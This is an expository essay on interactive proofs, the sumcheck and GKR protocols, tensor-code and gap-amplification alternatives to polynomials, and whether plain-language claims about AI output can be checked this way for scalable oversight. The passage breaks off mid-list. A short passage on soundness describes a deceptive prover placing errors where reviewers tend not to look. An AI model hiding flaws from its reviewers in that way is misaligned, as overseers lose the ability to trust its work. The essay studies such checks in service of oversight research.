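# Natural-language claims and the algebraic structure that interactive proofs need

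## What must a claim look like before it can be spot-checked?

An interactive proof lets a powerful but untrusted party convince a much weaker party that a claim is true. The two exchange messages, and the weaker party chooses its questions partly at random before accepting or rejecting the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed the idea in the mid-1980s. László Babai proposed it independently and tells the story in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). Interactive proofs became a standard tool in cryptography and in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have applied them to scalable oversight, the problem of how a person can check an AI system's work when there is too much of it, and it is too difficult, for the person to go through. The best-known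 results cover only claims that someone has first rewritten in an exact mathematical form, usually as statements about polynomials, and most of what people want to ask an AI does not come in that form.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. Training requires a verdict on each contract, and the verdict depends on every passage, but paying a lawyer to read the whole contract for one training label is far too expensive. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The answers take up only a few bits, but the evidence for them could be anywhere in the records.

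Programmers already face a version of this problem. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% of developers said they would rely on a human author's reasoning when reviewing non-trivial logic in a proposed code change. Only 15.0% would trust an AI's change because the tests pass, and about half would scrutinize it more strictly than a colleague's. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users checking agents' output in tedious, manual ways, with unit tests that scale poorly. A second AI reviewer helps only in part. In the experiments of *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different models matched 56.7% of the planted errors.

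An argument can be very long and still be checkable. Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of agents running its model Claude had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of the community library it builds on. People don't have to read it, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules. No one has written such rules for deciding whether a contract is sound.

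### Prover and verifier

Complexity theorists call the powerful party the prover and the weak one the verifier. In the contract example, the prover is the model that wrote the contract, and the verifier is whoever must accept or reject it using only a few hours or a few expert opinions. Two numbers describe how well a procedure works. Completeness is the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover argues for it honestly. Soundness error is the largest chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

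Arora and Barak's textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* illustrates completeness and soundness with a tasting. Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi, and Arthur doubts it. While her back is turned, he pours one of each into unmarked cups, choosing at random which drink goes on the left. She tastes both and names them, and they repeat this for fifty rounds. If she can tell them apart, she passes every round, so completeness is 100%. If she can't, she has to guess, and each guess is right half the time. The soundness error is her chance of guessing right all fifty times, which is $2^{-50}$, or less than one in a quadrillion. Fifty correct answers therefore convince Arthur, even though he can't taste the difference himself.

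In general the verifier's procedure must satisfy two conditions, which are lopsided on purpose:

- If the claim is true, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least $c$.
- If the claim is false, every prover makes the verifier accept with probability at most $s$.

Arora and Barak set $c = 2/3$ and $s = 1/3$. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) uses $c = 1$ and $s = 1/2$. The choice hardly matters, since repeating a procedure with soundness error 1/2 $k$ times reduces the error to $2^{-k}$.

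The idea is attractive for overseeing AI because the "every" in the second condition includes a prover that is cleverer than the verifier and has planned its deception in advance. The 56.7% from the code-review experiment gives less assurance because it is an average over errors that someone chose to plant. A prover that knew the reviewers' habits could put its errors where they tend not to look.

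### One false statement in ten thousand

The easiest way to check a long text is to spot-check it, which means reading a few randomly chosen parts and accepting the whole if those are in order. An auditor who checks thirty of a year's invoices is spot-checking. The method is close to useless against a rare error. If a report contains 10,000 independent statements and one is false, a reader who picks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it, so the soundness error is at least 99%. To have a 99% chance, the reader must check 9,900 statements. Repetition helps much less here than it did for Arthur, because each further hundred statements adds only one percentage point.

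A reader has to check more statements to find an error when a smaller share of them is false. If 100 of the 10,000 statements were false, a reader who checked about 450 at random would find at least one false statement 99% of the time. With 1,000 false statements, 44 checks would be enough, and with 5,000, seven would be. Seven would also be enough for a report of ten million statements if half of them were false.

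The goal is to rewrite the report so that a single false statement in the original corrupts about half the positions in the new version. Checking ten random positions would then miss the error about once in a thousand tries. Such a rewriting is an error-amplifying encoding.

An ordinary argument can be wrong in just one step, so a spot-check of a few steps can easily miss the error. This is true even when the steps depend on one another, because a false lemma on page 40 can leave every later step a valid inference from what came before. Madhu Sudan's survey *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* illustrates this with the familiar schoolroom "proofs" that 1 = 2, which hide one bad step among many good ones.

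Writing the argument in a formal language is not enough either. Sudan considers a logical formula with $n$ short clauses, each a condition on three true-or-false variables. The claim is that some assignment of values satisfies every clause, and the proof is that assignment. A verifier who picks one clause at random reads only three bits of the proof. If the claim is false, at least one clause fails, so the verifier catches the error with probability at least $1/n$. For many false claims, some assignment satisfies every clause but one, so the guarantee is no better than $1/n$. A critic of the formal version can point to the exact clause that fails, but a reader checking at random is no more likely to find that clause than to find the one false statement in the report.

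Repeating the bad line throughout the text to make it easier to find would not work, because the prover writes the text and a dishonest prover can leave out the copies, as Sanjeev Arora explains in his 2002 survey, *How NP Got a New Definition*. The encoding therefore has to withstand a prover who ignores its rules. In the constructions Arora surveys, the verifier reads a few randomly chosen places to check that the text is close to some correctly encoded text, and that this nearest correct text encodes a valid proof.

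Such encodings exist for formal proofs. A computer can rewrite a proof this way mechanically without making it much longer, and a verifier who then reads 300 bits accepts a false proof with probability of about $2^{-100}$. Arora adds that the proof must start out in a formal axiomatic system, "since computers do not understand English". Computers now handle English well enough, but their fluency does not provide the rule the theorem requires, which must settle whether any given string of symbols is a valid proof.

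### What a weak verifier can check

Complexity theorists describe the reach of a proof procedure by the class of claims it covers. They count a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

NP is the class of claims that, when true, have a short written proof which a verifier can check in polynomial time. Babai illustrates it with a fable in which the all-knowing but untrusted Merlin is the prover and King Arthur is the verifier. Arthur wants to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that nobody sits beside a man he will fight. If such a seating exists, Merlin writes it down and Arthur checks the 150 pairs of neighbours. If none exists, Merlin could list every arrangement and mark the quarrel in each, but the number of arrangements has 263 digits. Complexity theorists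 do not believe that such negative claims have short written proofs in general.

PSPACE is the class of claims that a computer can decide using polynomial memory, however long it takes. The claim that no valid seating exists is in PSPACE, because a computer can try every arrangement in turn, reusing the same memory. So is the claim that a particular player can force a win in a board game with a modest limit on the number of moves. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

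IP is the class of claims for which an interactive proof exists with a polynomial-time verifier. If the verifier's questions are predictable, conversation adds nothing to NP. The prover could work out the whole exchange beforehand and write it down, and the transcript would serve as an ordinary written proof. Random questions change this completely. In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for a large family of counting problems, in which one false answer forces the prover into further false answers until the verifier can catch one unaided. Adi Shamir extended the method within weeks, and the result was the theorem

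$$\mathrm{IP} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

A weak verifier that asks random questions can check any claim that is decidable in polynomial memory, and no others. Merlin can convince Arthur that no peaceful seating exists, though neither of them could write out the reasons case by case. Arthur gets what Babai calls "overwhelming statistical evidence", and he can make the chance of error as small as he likes. The theorem surprised people in the field. Babai had thought it plausible that interactive proofs could not handle even the claim that no peaceful seating exists.

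Completeness requires only that some prover can convince the verifier, and sets no limit on how much computation that prover needs. For PSPACE in general, the honest prover may need more computing time than anyone will ever have. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore introduced proofs that Goldreich's survey calls doubly-efficient. The honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time close to the length of the input, while soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. These proofs cover fewer claims, but a real machine could act as the prover, which matters for AI.

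### Polynomials and oracles

The proof that IP = PSPACE starts by turning the logical claim into a claim about a polynomial over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For example, the integers from 0 to 6 form a finite field if we replace every result with its remainder after division by 7. In this field, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. A polynomial is an expression built from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, such as $x^2 + 3x + 1$. Its degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so $x^2 + 3x + 1$ has degree 2 and $xy^2 + x$ has degree 3.

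Low-degree polynomials are useful to a verifier because two different ones have the same value at only a few points. Over the integers modulo 101, two different polynomials in $x$ of degree at most 2 agree at no more than 2 of the 101 points. If a prover states the wrong polynomial, it is therefore wrong at 99 or more points, and checking one at random will usually reveal the error. Nothing in the report of 10,000 statements made an error similarly likely to show up in a random check.

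To make use of this, somebody must be able to translate the claim, which requires an exact definition of every step behind it. Chen and colleagues note that the classical theorems assume a computation given in a well-defined mathematical manner, for instance as a program. But a verdict on a contract depends at some point on an expert's opinion that a passage is acceptable, and nobody can write that opinion out as a program. Chen and colleagues represent such a step as an oracle, a function that one can query but not inspect. A lawyer who answers yes or no when shown a clause is an oracle in this sense, and so is a large database that one can only query. Both parties can query the oracle, but neither has a formula for it that they could translate.

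It is unclear whether plain-language claims, such as those about what a program does, what an experiment showed or whether a decision was fair, have any error-amplifying encoding, with polynomials or without. If they don't, it is also unclear how much checking power the verifier loses. It might again have to read 9,900 statements out of 10,000, or something short of a full encoding might still let it detect a false claim by reading only a few.

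## How does the sumcheck protocol expose one false step with one random check?

The proof that IP = PSPACE relies on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a polynomial, summed over all 0/1 values of its variables, has a stated total. With 100 variables the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, about $10^{30}$, so the verifier can't add them up. Instead, the verifier exchanges 100 short messages with the prover and then evaluates the polynomial at a single random point.

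In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992), Lund, Fortnow and colleagues first used the technique to count the ways of pairing off $N$ boys with $N$ girls, given a list of acceptable pairs. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then adapted it to count the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A small formula is enough to show every part of the technique.

### From logic to arithmetic

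Suppose a building has a main alarm, a backup alarm and a generator, and write $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for whether each is on (1) or off (0). A safety rule requires at least one alarm to be on, and the generator to be on whenever the backup alarm is. As a formula, the rule is

$$(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_2 \text{ OR } x_3).$$

Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy it: 011, 100, 101 and 111. The prover's claim is that the number is four.

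Arithmetization rewrites the formula as a polynomial, one logical operation at a time:

- $x$ AND $y$ becomes $xy$.
- NOT $x$ becomes $1-x$.
- $x$ OR $y$ becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$.

The third replacement follows from the other two, because "$x$ or $y$" is true unless both are false. On inputs of 0 and 1 each polynomial gives the same answer as the operation it replaces, so the whole rule becomes

$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \bigl[1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\bigr]\cdot\bigl[1-x_2(1-x_3)\bigr].$$

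The polynomial $g$ equals 1 at the four satisfying assignments and 0 at the other four, so counting satisfying assignments is the same as summing $g$ over all eight inputs.

A computer can translate a formula into arithmetic without knowing what the formula is about, and the result stays short. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) shows that a formula with $S$ operations becomes at most $3S$ additions, subtractions and multiplications.

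The polynomial is also defined at points where the formula is not. No state of the alarms corresponds to the point (7, 5, 10), but over the integers modulo 101, $g(7,5,10)$ is $(-23)\times 46 = -1058$, which becomes 53 after adding 11 times 101. The verifier's check depends on values at points like this.

### Why a single difference spreads

A low-degree extension of a table is a low-degree polynomial that matches the table on 0/1 inputs and is also defined at every other point of the field. The polynomial $g$ is a low-degree extension of the alarm rule's truth table. A table that comes from no formula at all has one too. For a table $f$ with two input bits, it is

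$$f(0,0)(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+f(0,1)(1-x_1)x_2+f(1,0)x_1(1-x_2)+f(1,1)x_1x_2.$$

Each product of variables equals 1 at its own input and 0 at the other three, so the polynomial equals the table's entry at every input. The same method works for any number of bits. The polynomial is multilinear, meaning no variable has an exponent above 1, and Thaler proves that every table has exactly one multilinear extension.

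A truth table has more than one polynomial extension if variables can have degree above 1. The alarm polynomial $g$ has degree 2 in $x_2$. The multilinear extension of the same truth table is $x_1(1-x_2)+x_2x_3$, which agrees with $g$ on all eight 0/1 inputs but equals 22 at (7, 5, 10), where $g$ equals 53. Agreeing on what the rule means for actual alarms does not determine the polynomial, so the prover and verifier have to settle on one before they start.

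The extra points are useful because of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. By the lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$, in any number of variables, over a field $\mathbb{F}$ with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements equals zero on at most a fraction $d/|\mathbb{F}|$ of the points. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree only where their difference is zero, so they agree on at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$ of the points.

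Someone could number the 10,000 statements in the earlier report with 14 binary digits and record a verdict of 0 or 1 on each in a table. The multilinear extension of this table has 14 variables and degree at most 14. If a second table differs in a single verdict, the two extensions still differ at about 87% of points over the field of integers modulo 101. Modulo the prime $2^{61}-1$, they agree at fewer than one point in $10^{17}$. Thaler calls the extension a "distance-amplifying" encoding for this reason.

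The verifier can't tell from the encoding alone which table is right. To compare a prover's table with the correct one, even at one random point, the verifier needs the value of the correct table's extension at that point. Computing that value from the table takes about as long as reading the whole table. The sumcheck protocol helps by checking the sum of all the entries. When the entries come from a short formula, the verifier can compute the one value it needs directly from the formula.

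### The rounds

Suppose the prover falsely claims that five assignments satisfy the alarm rule. The verifier could ask for two partial counts, one with the main alarm off and one with it on. The true counts are 1 and 3. The prover's numbers must add up to 5, so it can report 1 and 4 and keep the error in one half. The verifier picks a half at random, asks the prover to split that count again, and continues until it reaches a single assignment it can check.

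MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026) use a scheme of this kind to explain what goes wrong without polynomials. The verifier succeeds only if it guesses the false half every time. The probability of this is 1/8 for three variables and $2^{-100}$ for a hundred, so the scheme is no better than checking one randomly chosen assignment.

In the sumcheck protocol the prover sends a polynomial in one variable instead of two numbers. The polynomial gives both partial counts, at 0 and at 1, and it also has a value at every other point of the field. Let $C_0$ be the claimed total of a polynomial $g$ in $n$ variables. Round $j$ goes as follows:

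1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_j(X)$. If the prover is honest, this is the sum of $g(r_1,\dots,r_{j-1},X,x_{j+1},\dots,x_n)$ over all 0/1 values of the variables after $x_j$.
2. The verifier rejects if the degree of $s_j$ is higher than the degree of $g$ in $x_j$, or if $s_j(0)+s_j(1)$ differs from $C_{j-1}$.
3. Otherwise the verifier picks a random field element $r_j$, sends it to the prover, and sets $C_j = s_j(r_j)$. This is the claim for the next round.

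After the last round no variables are left to sum over. The verifier computes $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ itself and accepts only if the answer equals $C_n$.

### One lie from start to finish

For the alarm rule, the honest first message is $2X+1$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. If the prover has claimed 5, the verifier would reject this line, so the prover has to send a different one, such as $3X+1$, whose values 1 and 4 add up to 5.

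The difference between the two lines is $X$, so they agree only at $X=0$. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the claim carried into the next round is true, and the prover can escape detection by being honest from then on. If the verifier picks any of the other 100 points, the prover must defend a new false claim. No other false line would improve the prover's chances, because two different lines agree at no more than one point and the prover must send its line before it learns the random point.

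Suppose the verifier picks $r_1=7$. The honest value is 15 and the lying prover's value is 22, so the prover must now send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. Here is one way to continue the lie, with final values reduced modulo 101:

| Round | Honest message | Lying message | Random point | Honest value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2X+1$ | $3X+1$ | 7 | 15 | 22 |
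| 2 | $14-19X+6X^2$ | $14-5X-X^2$ | 5 | 69 | 65 |
| 3 | $92-115X$ | $92-119X$ | 10 | 53 | 13 |

In round 2 the polynomials may have degree 2, so the prover can make its false message agree with the honest one at two points. It chooses 0 and 2, but the verifier picks 5. In round 3 the messages agree only at 0, and the verifier picks 10. Every false message passes the addition check in its own round, so the verifier detects the lie only at the end, when it computes $g(7,5,10)$ and gets 53 instead of the prover's 13.

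To have a false total accepted, a prover must at some point send a wrong polynomial that matches the right one at the verifier's random point. If $g$ has degree $d_j$ in its $j$th variable, the chance of this in round $j$ is at most $d_j/|\mathbb{F}|$. Adding up the rounds gives the bound that Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, states for the whole protocol:

$$\text{soundness error} \le \frac{d_1+d_2+\cdots+d_n}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

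The alarm polynomial has degrees 1, 2 and 1 in its three variables, so a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 4/101, or 3.96%. The strategy in the table succeeds about 3.91% of the time, so the bound is nearly tight. Over the integers modulo $2^{61}-1$, the probability is at most about 2 in $10^{18}$.

The field must also be large enough to distinguish different totals. Modulo 101, 4 and 105 are the same number. A count over eight assignments can't reach 105, but an exact count over 100 variables needs a field with more than $2^{100}$ elements.

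Without the verifier's degree check, the protocol would fail. In round 1, a prover could send a polynomial that equals $2X+1$ everywhere except at $X=1$, where it equals 4 instead of 3. The values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5 as required, and the verifier would have only a 1 in 101 chance of picking $X=1$, the only point where the two polynomials differ. Such a polynomial has degree 100, so a verifier that allows only degree 1 rejects it immediately. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), which gives a machine-checked proof of the protocol's completeness and soundness, points out that the soundness proof relies on this check.

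### Claims with "for every" and "there exists"

The claim that a player can force a win in a board game is not a count. It has the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that ...", followed by a formula that is true of won positions. If the moves are written in binary, each "for every" or "there is" covers a variable with two possible values. "For every $x$" is then an AND of two cases and "there is an $x$" is an OR. For a polynomial $p$, they become

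$$p(0)\,p(1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-p(0))(1-p(1)).$$

The claim is true exactly when the whole expression equals 1. The prover and verifier can remove these operations one at a time, much as they remove the sums in the sumcheck protocol.

Unlike addition, multiplication raises the degree. When $p$ contains other variables, each "for every" or "there is" can double their exponents, so $n$ quantifiers can multiply the degree by $2^n$. The verifier would not have time to read a polynomial that long.

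In *Notes on Complexity Theory*, Katz (2011) keeps the polynomial's degree low by replacing $x^k$ with $x$, a method that Lund and colleagues credit to Shen. This doesn't change the polynomial's value on 0/1 inputs, since $0^k=0$ and $1^k=1$. For example, $x_1^5x_2^4+x_1^6+x_1^7x_2$ becomes $2x_1x_2+x_1$. Shamir's original proof used dummy variables to keep the degree low.

The replacement does change the values elsewhere. For example, it changes the alarm polynomial's value at (7, 5, 10) from 53 to 22. The verifier therefore has to check each replacement, and the protocol gives each one its own round with a fresh random point. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of three variables each, Katz's bound on the total soundness error is $(3mn+n^2)/|\mathbb{F}|$. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and the field of $2^{61}-1$ elements, this is less than one in ten trillion.

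### Data and long computations

The verifier can also apply sumcheck to claims about data. Thaler's example is the number of triangles in a network. In a network of friends, a triangle is three people who are all friends with one another. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if $x$ and $y$ are friends and 0 otherwise. Summing $f(x,y)f(y,z)f(x,z)$ over all ordered triples of people counts each triangle six times.

With 1,024 people, each person's number takes ten bits. Replacing $f$ by its multilinear extension gives a polynomial in 30 variables, with degree 2 in each. The protocol then takes 30 rounds, whereas a direct count goes through about a billion triples. For the final check, the verifier needs three values of the extension and can compute each from the roughly one million entries of the friendship table.

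Most computations don't reduce to one sum. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, handles them by applying sumcheck repeatedly. It treats a computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. Each operation, called a gate, takes its two inputs from the layer below. The bottom layer is the input and the top layer is the answer.

A naive verifier could ask for the two values that feed the answer, follow one of them at random to the next layer, and continue down to the input. If the answer is wrong, at least one value in each layer must be wrong too, but the verifier may have to guess which one every time. In a circuit with 20 layers, its chance of catching the error could be only about one in a million.

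GKR replaces the single values by low-degree extensions. Let $V_i(p)$ be the value of gate $p$ in layer $i$, counting down from the top. Let $\mathrm{ADD}_i(p,u,w)$ be 1 if gate $p$ adds gates $u$ and $w$ of the next layer, and 0 otherwise, and define $\mathrm{MULT}_i$ in the same way for multiplication. Then

$$V_i(p)=\sum_{u,w}\Bigl[\mathrm{ADD}_i(p,u,w)\bigl(V_{i+1}(u)+V_{i+1}(w)\bigr)+\mathrm{MULT}_i(p,u,w)\,V_{i+1}(u)\,V_{i+1}(w)\Bigr].$$

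Once every function here is extended to the whole field, the sumcheck protocol can verify the sum on the right-hand side. This reduces a claim about one value of layer $i$'s extension to a claim about layer $i+1$'s extension at two random points.

If the verifier checked both points separately, the number of claims would double at each layer. In Goldreich's account, the prover instead sends a one-variable polynomial that gives the extension's values along the line through the two points. The verifier checks this polynomial against the sumcheck result and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim. Lund and colleagues had earlier merged two claims in the same way.

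At the bottom layer, the claim is about the value of the input's extension at a random point. The verifier has the input, so it can check this value without the prover. If the answer at the top is wrong, the claimed value at this point is also wrong with high probability, so the verifier can catch the error without examining any of the gates in between. For 20 layers of about a million gates each, the protocol takes around 800 rounds of sumcheck, in which the prover sends fewer than 3,000 numbers.

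GKR is doubly efficient. According to MIT's notes, the honest prover in Shamir's protocol needs at least $2^{S\log T}$ steps to prove a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory. However, GKR suits shallow circuits, since the number of rounds grows with the number of layers. The circuit's wiring must also follow a regular pattern, so that the verifier can evaluate the extensions of $\mathrm{ADD}_i$ and $\mathrm{MULT}_i$ without going through the whole circuit.

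Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which fit sumcheck well. *Sable* (2026) uses sumcheck to prove that a large language model's computation is correct to the last bit. Such a proof could show that a particular model produced a particular contract from a particular prompt, but not that the contract is good, because that claim is not part of the computation.

### What the protocol demands of a claim

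A claim about a contract, or about anything else, has to meet four demands before a verifier can check it this way.

1. It needs an exact syntax built from simple operations. The alarm rule became a polynomial because it consists of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and each of these has a fixed replacement. Some numerical imprecision is tolerable. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, adapt the protocol to sums that are only approximately right, as happens when computers round their results. Their version still starts from a low-degree polynomial, though, so it does not help with a word like "reasonable" that nobody has defined.

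2. It needs a meaning at points that are not 0/1 inputs. From the first random choice onwards, the verifier in the example was no longer asking about any possible state of the alarms. The values at the new points also have to fit together as one polynomial, so filling them in arbitrarily would not work.

3. The polynomial must have low degree compared with the size of the field, so that different claims differ almost everywhere. Otherwise a false message can match the true one at nearly every point, as the degree-100 polynomial did. Other error-correcting codes can also keep different claims far apart, and some proof systems use them in place of polynomials.

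4. The verifier must be able to evaluate the final random point itself. Thaler notes that, apart from limits on the degrees, this is all the verifier needs to know about the polynomial. It can run every earlier round without knowing what the claim is about. For the alarm rule the last step takes a few multiplications, and for the network of friends it takes a pass through the data. A lawyer's opinion of a clause comes with no value at a point like (7, 5, 10) and no formula for computing one, so it fails both this demand and the second.

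## Does the encoding have to use polynomials?

Polynomials don't appear in the statement of the theorem IP = PSPACE, yet for about twenty years every known proof of it relied on them. Another encoding might work if the protocol only needs some property that polynomials have, but if it needs polynomials themselves, informal claims are unlikely to fit it.

### Codes and distance

The usual explanation for using low-degree polynomials is that they form a good error-correcting code. A code is a rule that turns each message into a longer string, called its codeword. Engineers use codes on noisy channels so that the receiver can recover the message even if some symbols arrive wrong. The distance of a code is the smallest fraction of positions at which two different codewords differ.

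One simple code appends the sum of a message's entries, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(a, b, a+b)$. Codewords for different messages differ in at least two of the three positions, so the distance is 2/3. If the codeword instead lists the values of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ at every point of a field $\mathbb{F}$, the distance is at least $1 - d/|\mathbb{F}|$ by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which is close to 1 when $|\mathbb{F}|$ is much larger than $d$. Ordinary prose has almost no distance, since two coherent contracts can differ only by the word "not".

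Meir, in *IP = PSPACE using Error-Correcting Codes*, asked whether the proof works because of the encoding's distance. Suppose no assignment satisfies one formula with 100 variables, and exactly one assignment satisfies another. Their truth tables have $2^{100}$ entries and differ in only one. Under an encoding with distance 1/2, the encoded tables would differ in at least half their positions. If the verifier could look up positions in the encoding, one random lookup would reveal the difference with probability at least 1/2.

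However, the standard proof doesn't quite do this. It turns the contradictory formula "$x$ AND NOT $x$" into $x(1-x)$, which is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ but $-2$ at $x=2$. A proper encoding of the formula's all-zero truth table would be zero everywhere. The standard proof also keeps degrees low by replacing $x^k$ with $x$, which makes no sense for codes in general.

### IP = PSPACE with spreadsheets

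Meir replaces polynomials in several variables with tensor codes. To encode a table of numbers in a tensor code, apply a code to every row, and then to every column of the result. With the code that appends a total, this gives a spreadsheet with row totals, column totals and a grand total:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}3&1&4\\2&5&7\\5&6&11\end{pmatrix}$$

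Changing the 5 to a 6 also changes its row total, its column total and the grand total, so four of the nine positions change. In general, the distance of a tensor code is the product of the distances of the codes that form it, here $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. The construction works in any number of dimensions, and polynomials are a special case of it. Polynomials in $m$ variables with degree at most $d$ in each variable are the tensor code built from one-variable polynomials of degree at most $d$.

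Sumcheck works on any tensor code. In each round, the honest prover's message is a sum of many codewords of the basic code, and a sum of codewords is again a codeword. (If you add up several spreadsheet rows, totals included, the result still has the right total.) The prover therefore sends a codeword where it would otherwise send a polynomial. The verifier checks that the message is a codeword, which takes the place of the degree check, and that it fits the current claim. Then it picks a random position. If the basic code has distance $\delta$, a wrong codeword matches the right one there with probability at most $1-\delta$, so over $m$ rounds

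$$\text{soundness error} \le m(1-\delta).$$

The spreadsheet code is far too weak for this because its error can be as high as 1/3 in every round. For 100 variables, a code with a distance of 99.5% keeps the total error to at most 1/2, and such codes can be built without polynomials.

Arithmetization also requires multiplication, and polynomials have an advantage here because the product of two low-degree polynomials also has fairly low degree. In most codes, multiplying two codewords position by position doesn't give a codeword. For example, if the third entry must be the sum of the first two, $(1,2,3)$ and $(4,5,9)$ are codewords, but their product $(4,10,27)$ is not, because 4 + 10 is 14.

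Meir gets around this by copying one codeword into every row of a table and the other into every column of a second table. Multiplying the tables position by position gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\1&2&3\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}4&4&4\\5&5&5\\9&9&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&8&12\\5&10&15\\9&18&27\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every total in the result is right, and the products 4 and 10 appear on the diagonal. The trick works only once, because the result no longer has identical rows or columns. Meir can extend it to more multiplications, but the codewords then grow exponentially with the number of multiplications.

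He therefore rewrites the formula so that one multiplication is enough. Each occurrence of a variable gets its own name, and equality constraints tie the copies together. In the alarm rule only $x_2$ occurs twice, so the rule becomes

$$(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_2' \text{ OR } x_3), \quad\text{with } x_2 = x_2'.$$

The parts of the formula now share no variables, so tensor products can encode it piece by piece. The equality constraints are easy to encode separately, since copies of a variable can agree in only two ways, all 0 or all 1. A single multiplication then combines the two encodings.

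To check the claim that no assignment satisfies a formula, the protocol uses two codewords. The table codeword encodes the formula's truth table. It is zero everywhere if the claim is true and nonzero in at least half its positions if the claim is false, but the verifier can't compute its values. The formula codeword is the product described above. It agrees with the truth table on 0/1 inputs, and the verifier can compute any of its values quickly. The verifier picks a random position in the table codeword, the prover claims that the value there is zero, and sumcheck reduces this to a claim about one position of the formula codeword. If the original claim is false, the verifier rejects at least a quarter of the time, and repeating the protocol brings that probability as close to 1 as desired.

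For the rest of PSPACE, each "for every" or "there is" needs its own multiplication. Before each multiplication, the protocol uses sumcheck to move to fresh encodings that can still be multiplied. Replacing $x^k$ with $x$ serves the same purpose in the standard proof.

Goldreich described himself as one of the researchers most annoyed by the mysterious role of polynomials in the original proof, and he welcomed Meir's answer that tensor codes are enough. He reads the 0/1 positions as assignments and the other positions as only check values, like the totals in the spreadsheet. So a point like (7, 5, 10) doesn't have to mean anything about alarms or contracts, but the verifier still has to be able to compute the value at that point from the claim.

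Polynomials remain very convenient in practice. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2019), in *Local Proofs Approaching the Witness Length*, noted that all known short proofs of this kind relied on codes that allow multiplication, which at least double the length of the message. They encode a satisfying assignment with a more compact tensor code, though their construction still uses polynomials in part. The arithmetic doesn't have to be over a finite field either. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, adapt the GKR protocol to complex numbers that both parties round. The prover shows that a stated output is close to the exact output of a circuit, so the circuit must still be defined exactly.

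### Growing one violation into many

Arora surveys encodings of formal proofs that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits. The PCP theorem guarantees that such encodings exist, and its original proof also used low-degree polynomials. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) gives another proof, which works mainly with graphs.

Dinur starts from a list of constraints, each of which specifies the acceptable combinations of values for a few variables. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into three time slots, and no student may have two exams at once. Each pair of exams with a student in common gives one constraint, which allows six of the nine combinations of slots.

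The unsat value of a system of constraints is the smallest fraction of the constraints that an assignment can violate. It is 0 if the school can avoid every clash. If it can't, every timetable has at least one clash, but with 10,000 constraints the unsat value may be only 1/10,000. A verifier who checks random pairs in the prover's timetable then has the same trouble as the reader looking for one false statement in 10,000.

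Each round of Dinur's method turns a system $G$ into a new system $G'$ with

$$\mathrm{UNSAT}(G') \ge \min\bigl(2\cdot\mathrm{UNSAT}(G),\ \alpha\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive constant. If some assignment satisfies all of $G$, some assignment also satisfies all of $G'$. The new system is larger by at most a constant factor.

Suppose for illustration that $\alpha$ is 10%. Starting from 0.01%, the unsat value is at least 0.02% after one round and 5.12% after nine, and it reaches 10% in the tenth. Then 44 random checks are enough, as for the report with 1,000 false statements, whatever the prover has written down. The $\alpha$ in Dinur's proof is much smaller, so the verifier needs more checks, but their number doesn't depend on the size of the original system. A larger system needs more rounds, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints,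 so the final system is still of polynomial size.

A round has three steps:

1. Think of the system as a graph in which each exam is a point and each constraint is a line between two points. Dinur splits exams with many constraints into copies, joined by equality constraints. Then she adds lines whose constraints always hold, until the graph is an expander, meaning that each point has few lines but the graph has no bottlenecks. This lowers the unsat value by a constant factor.

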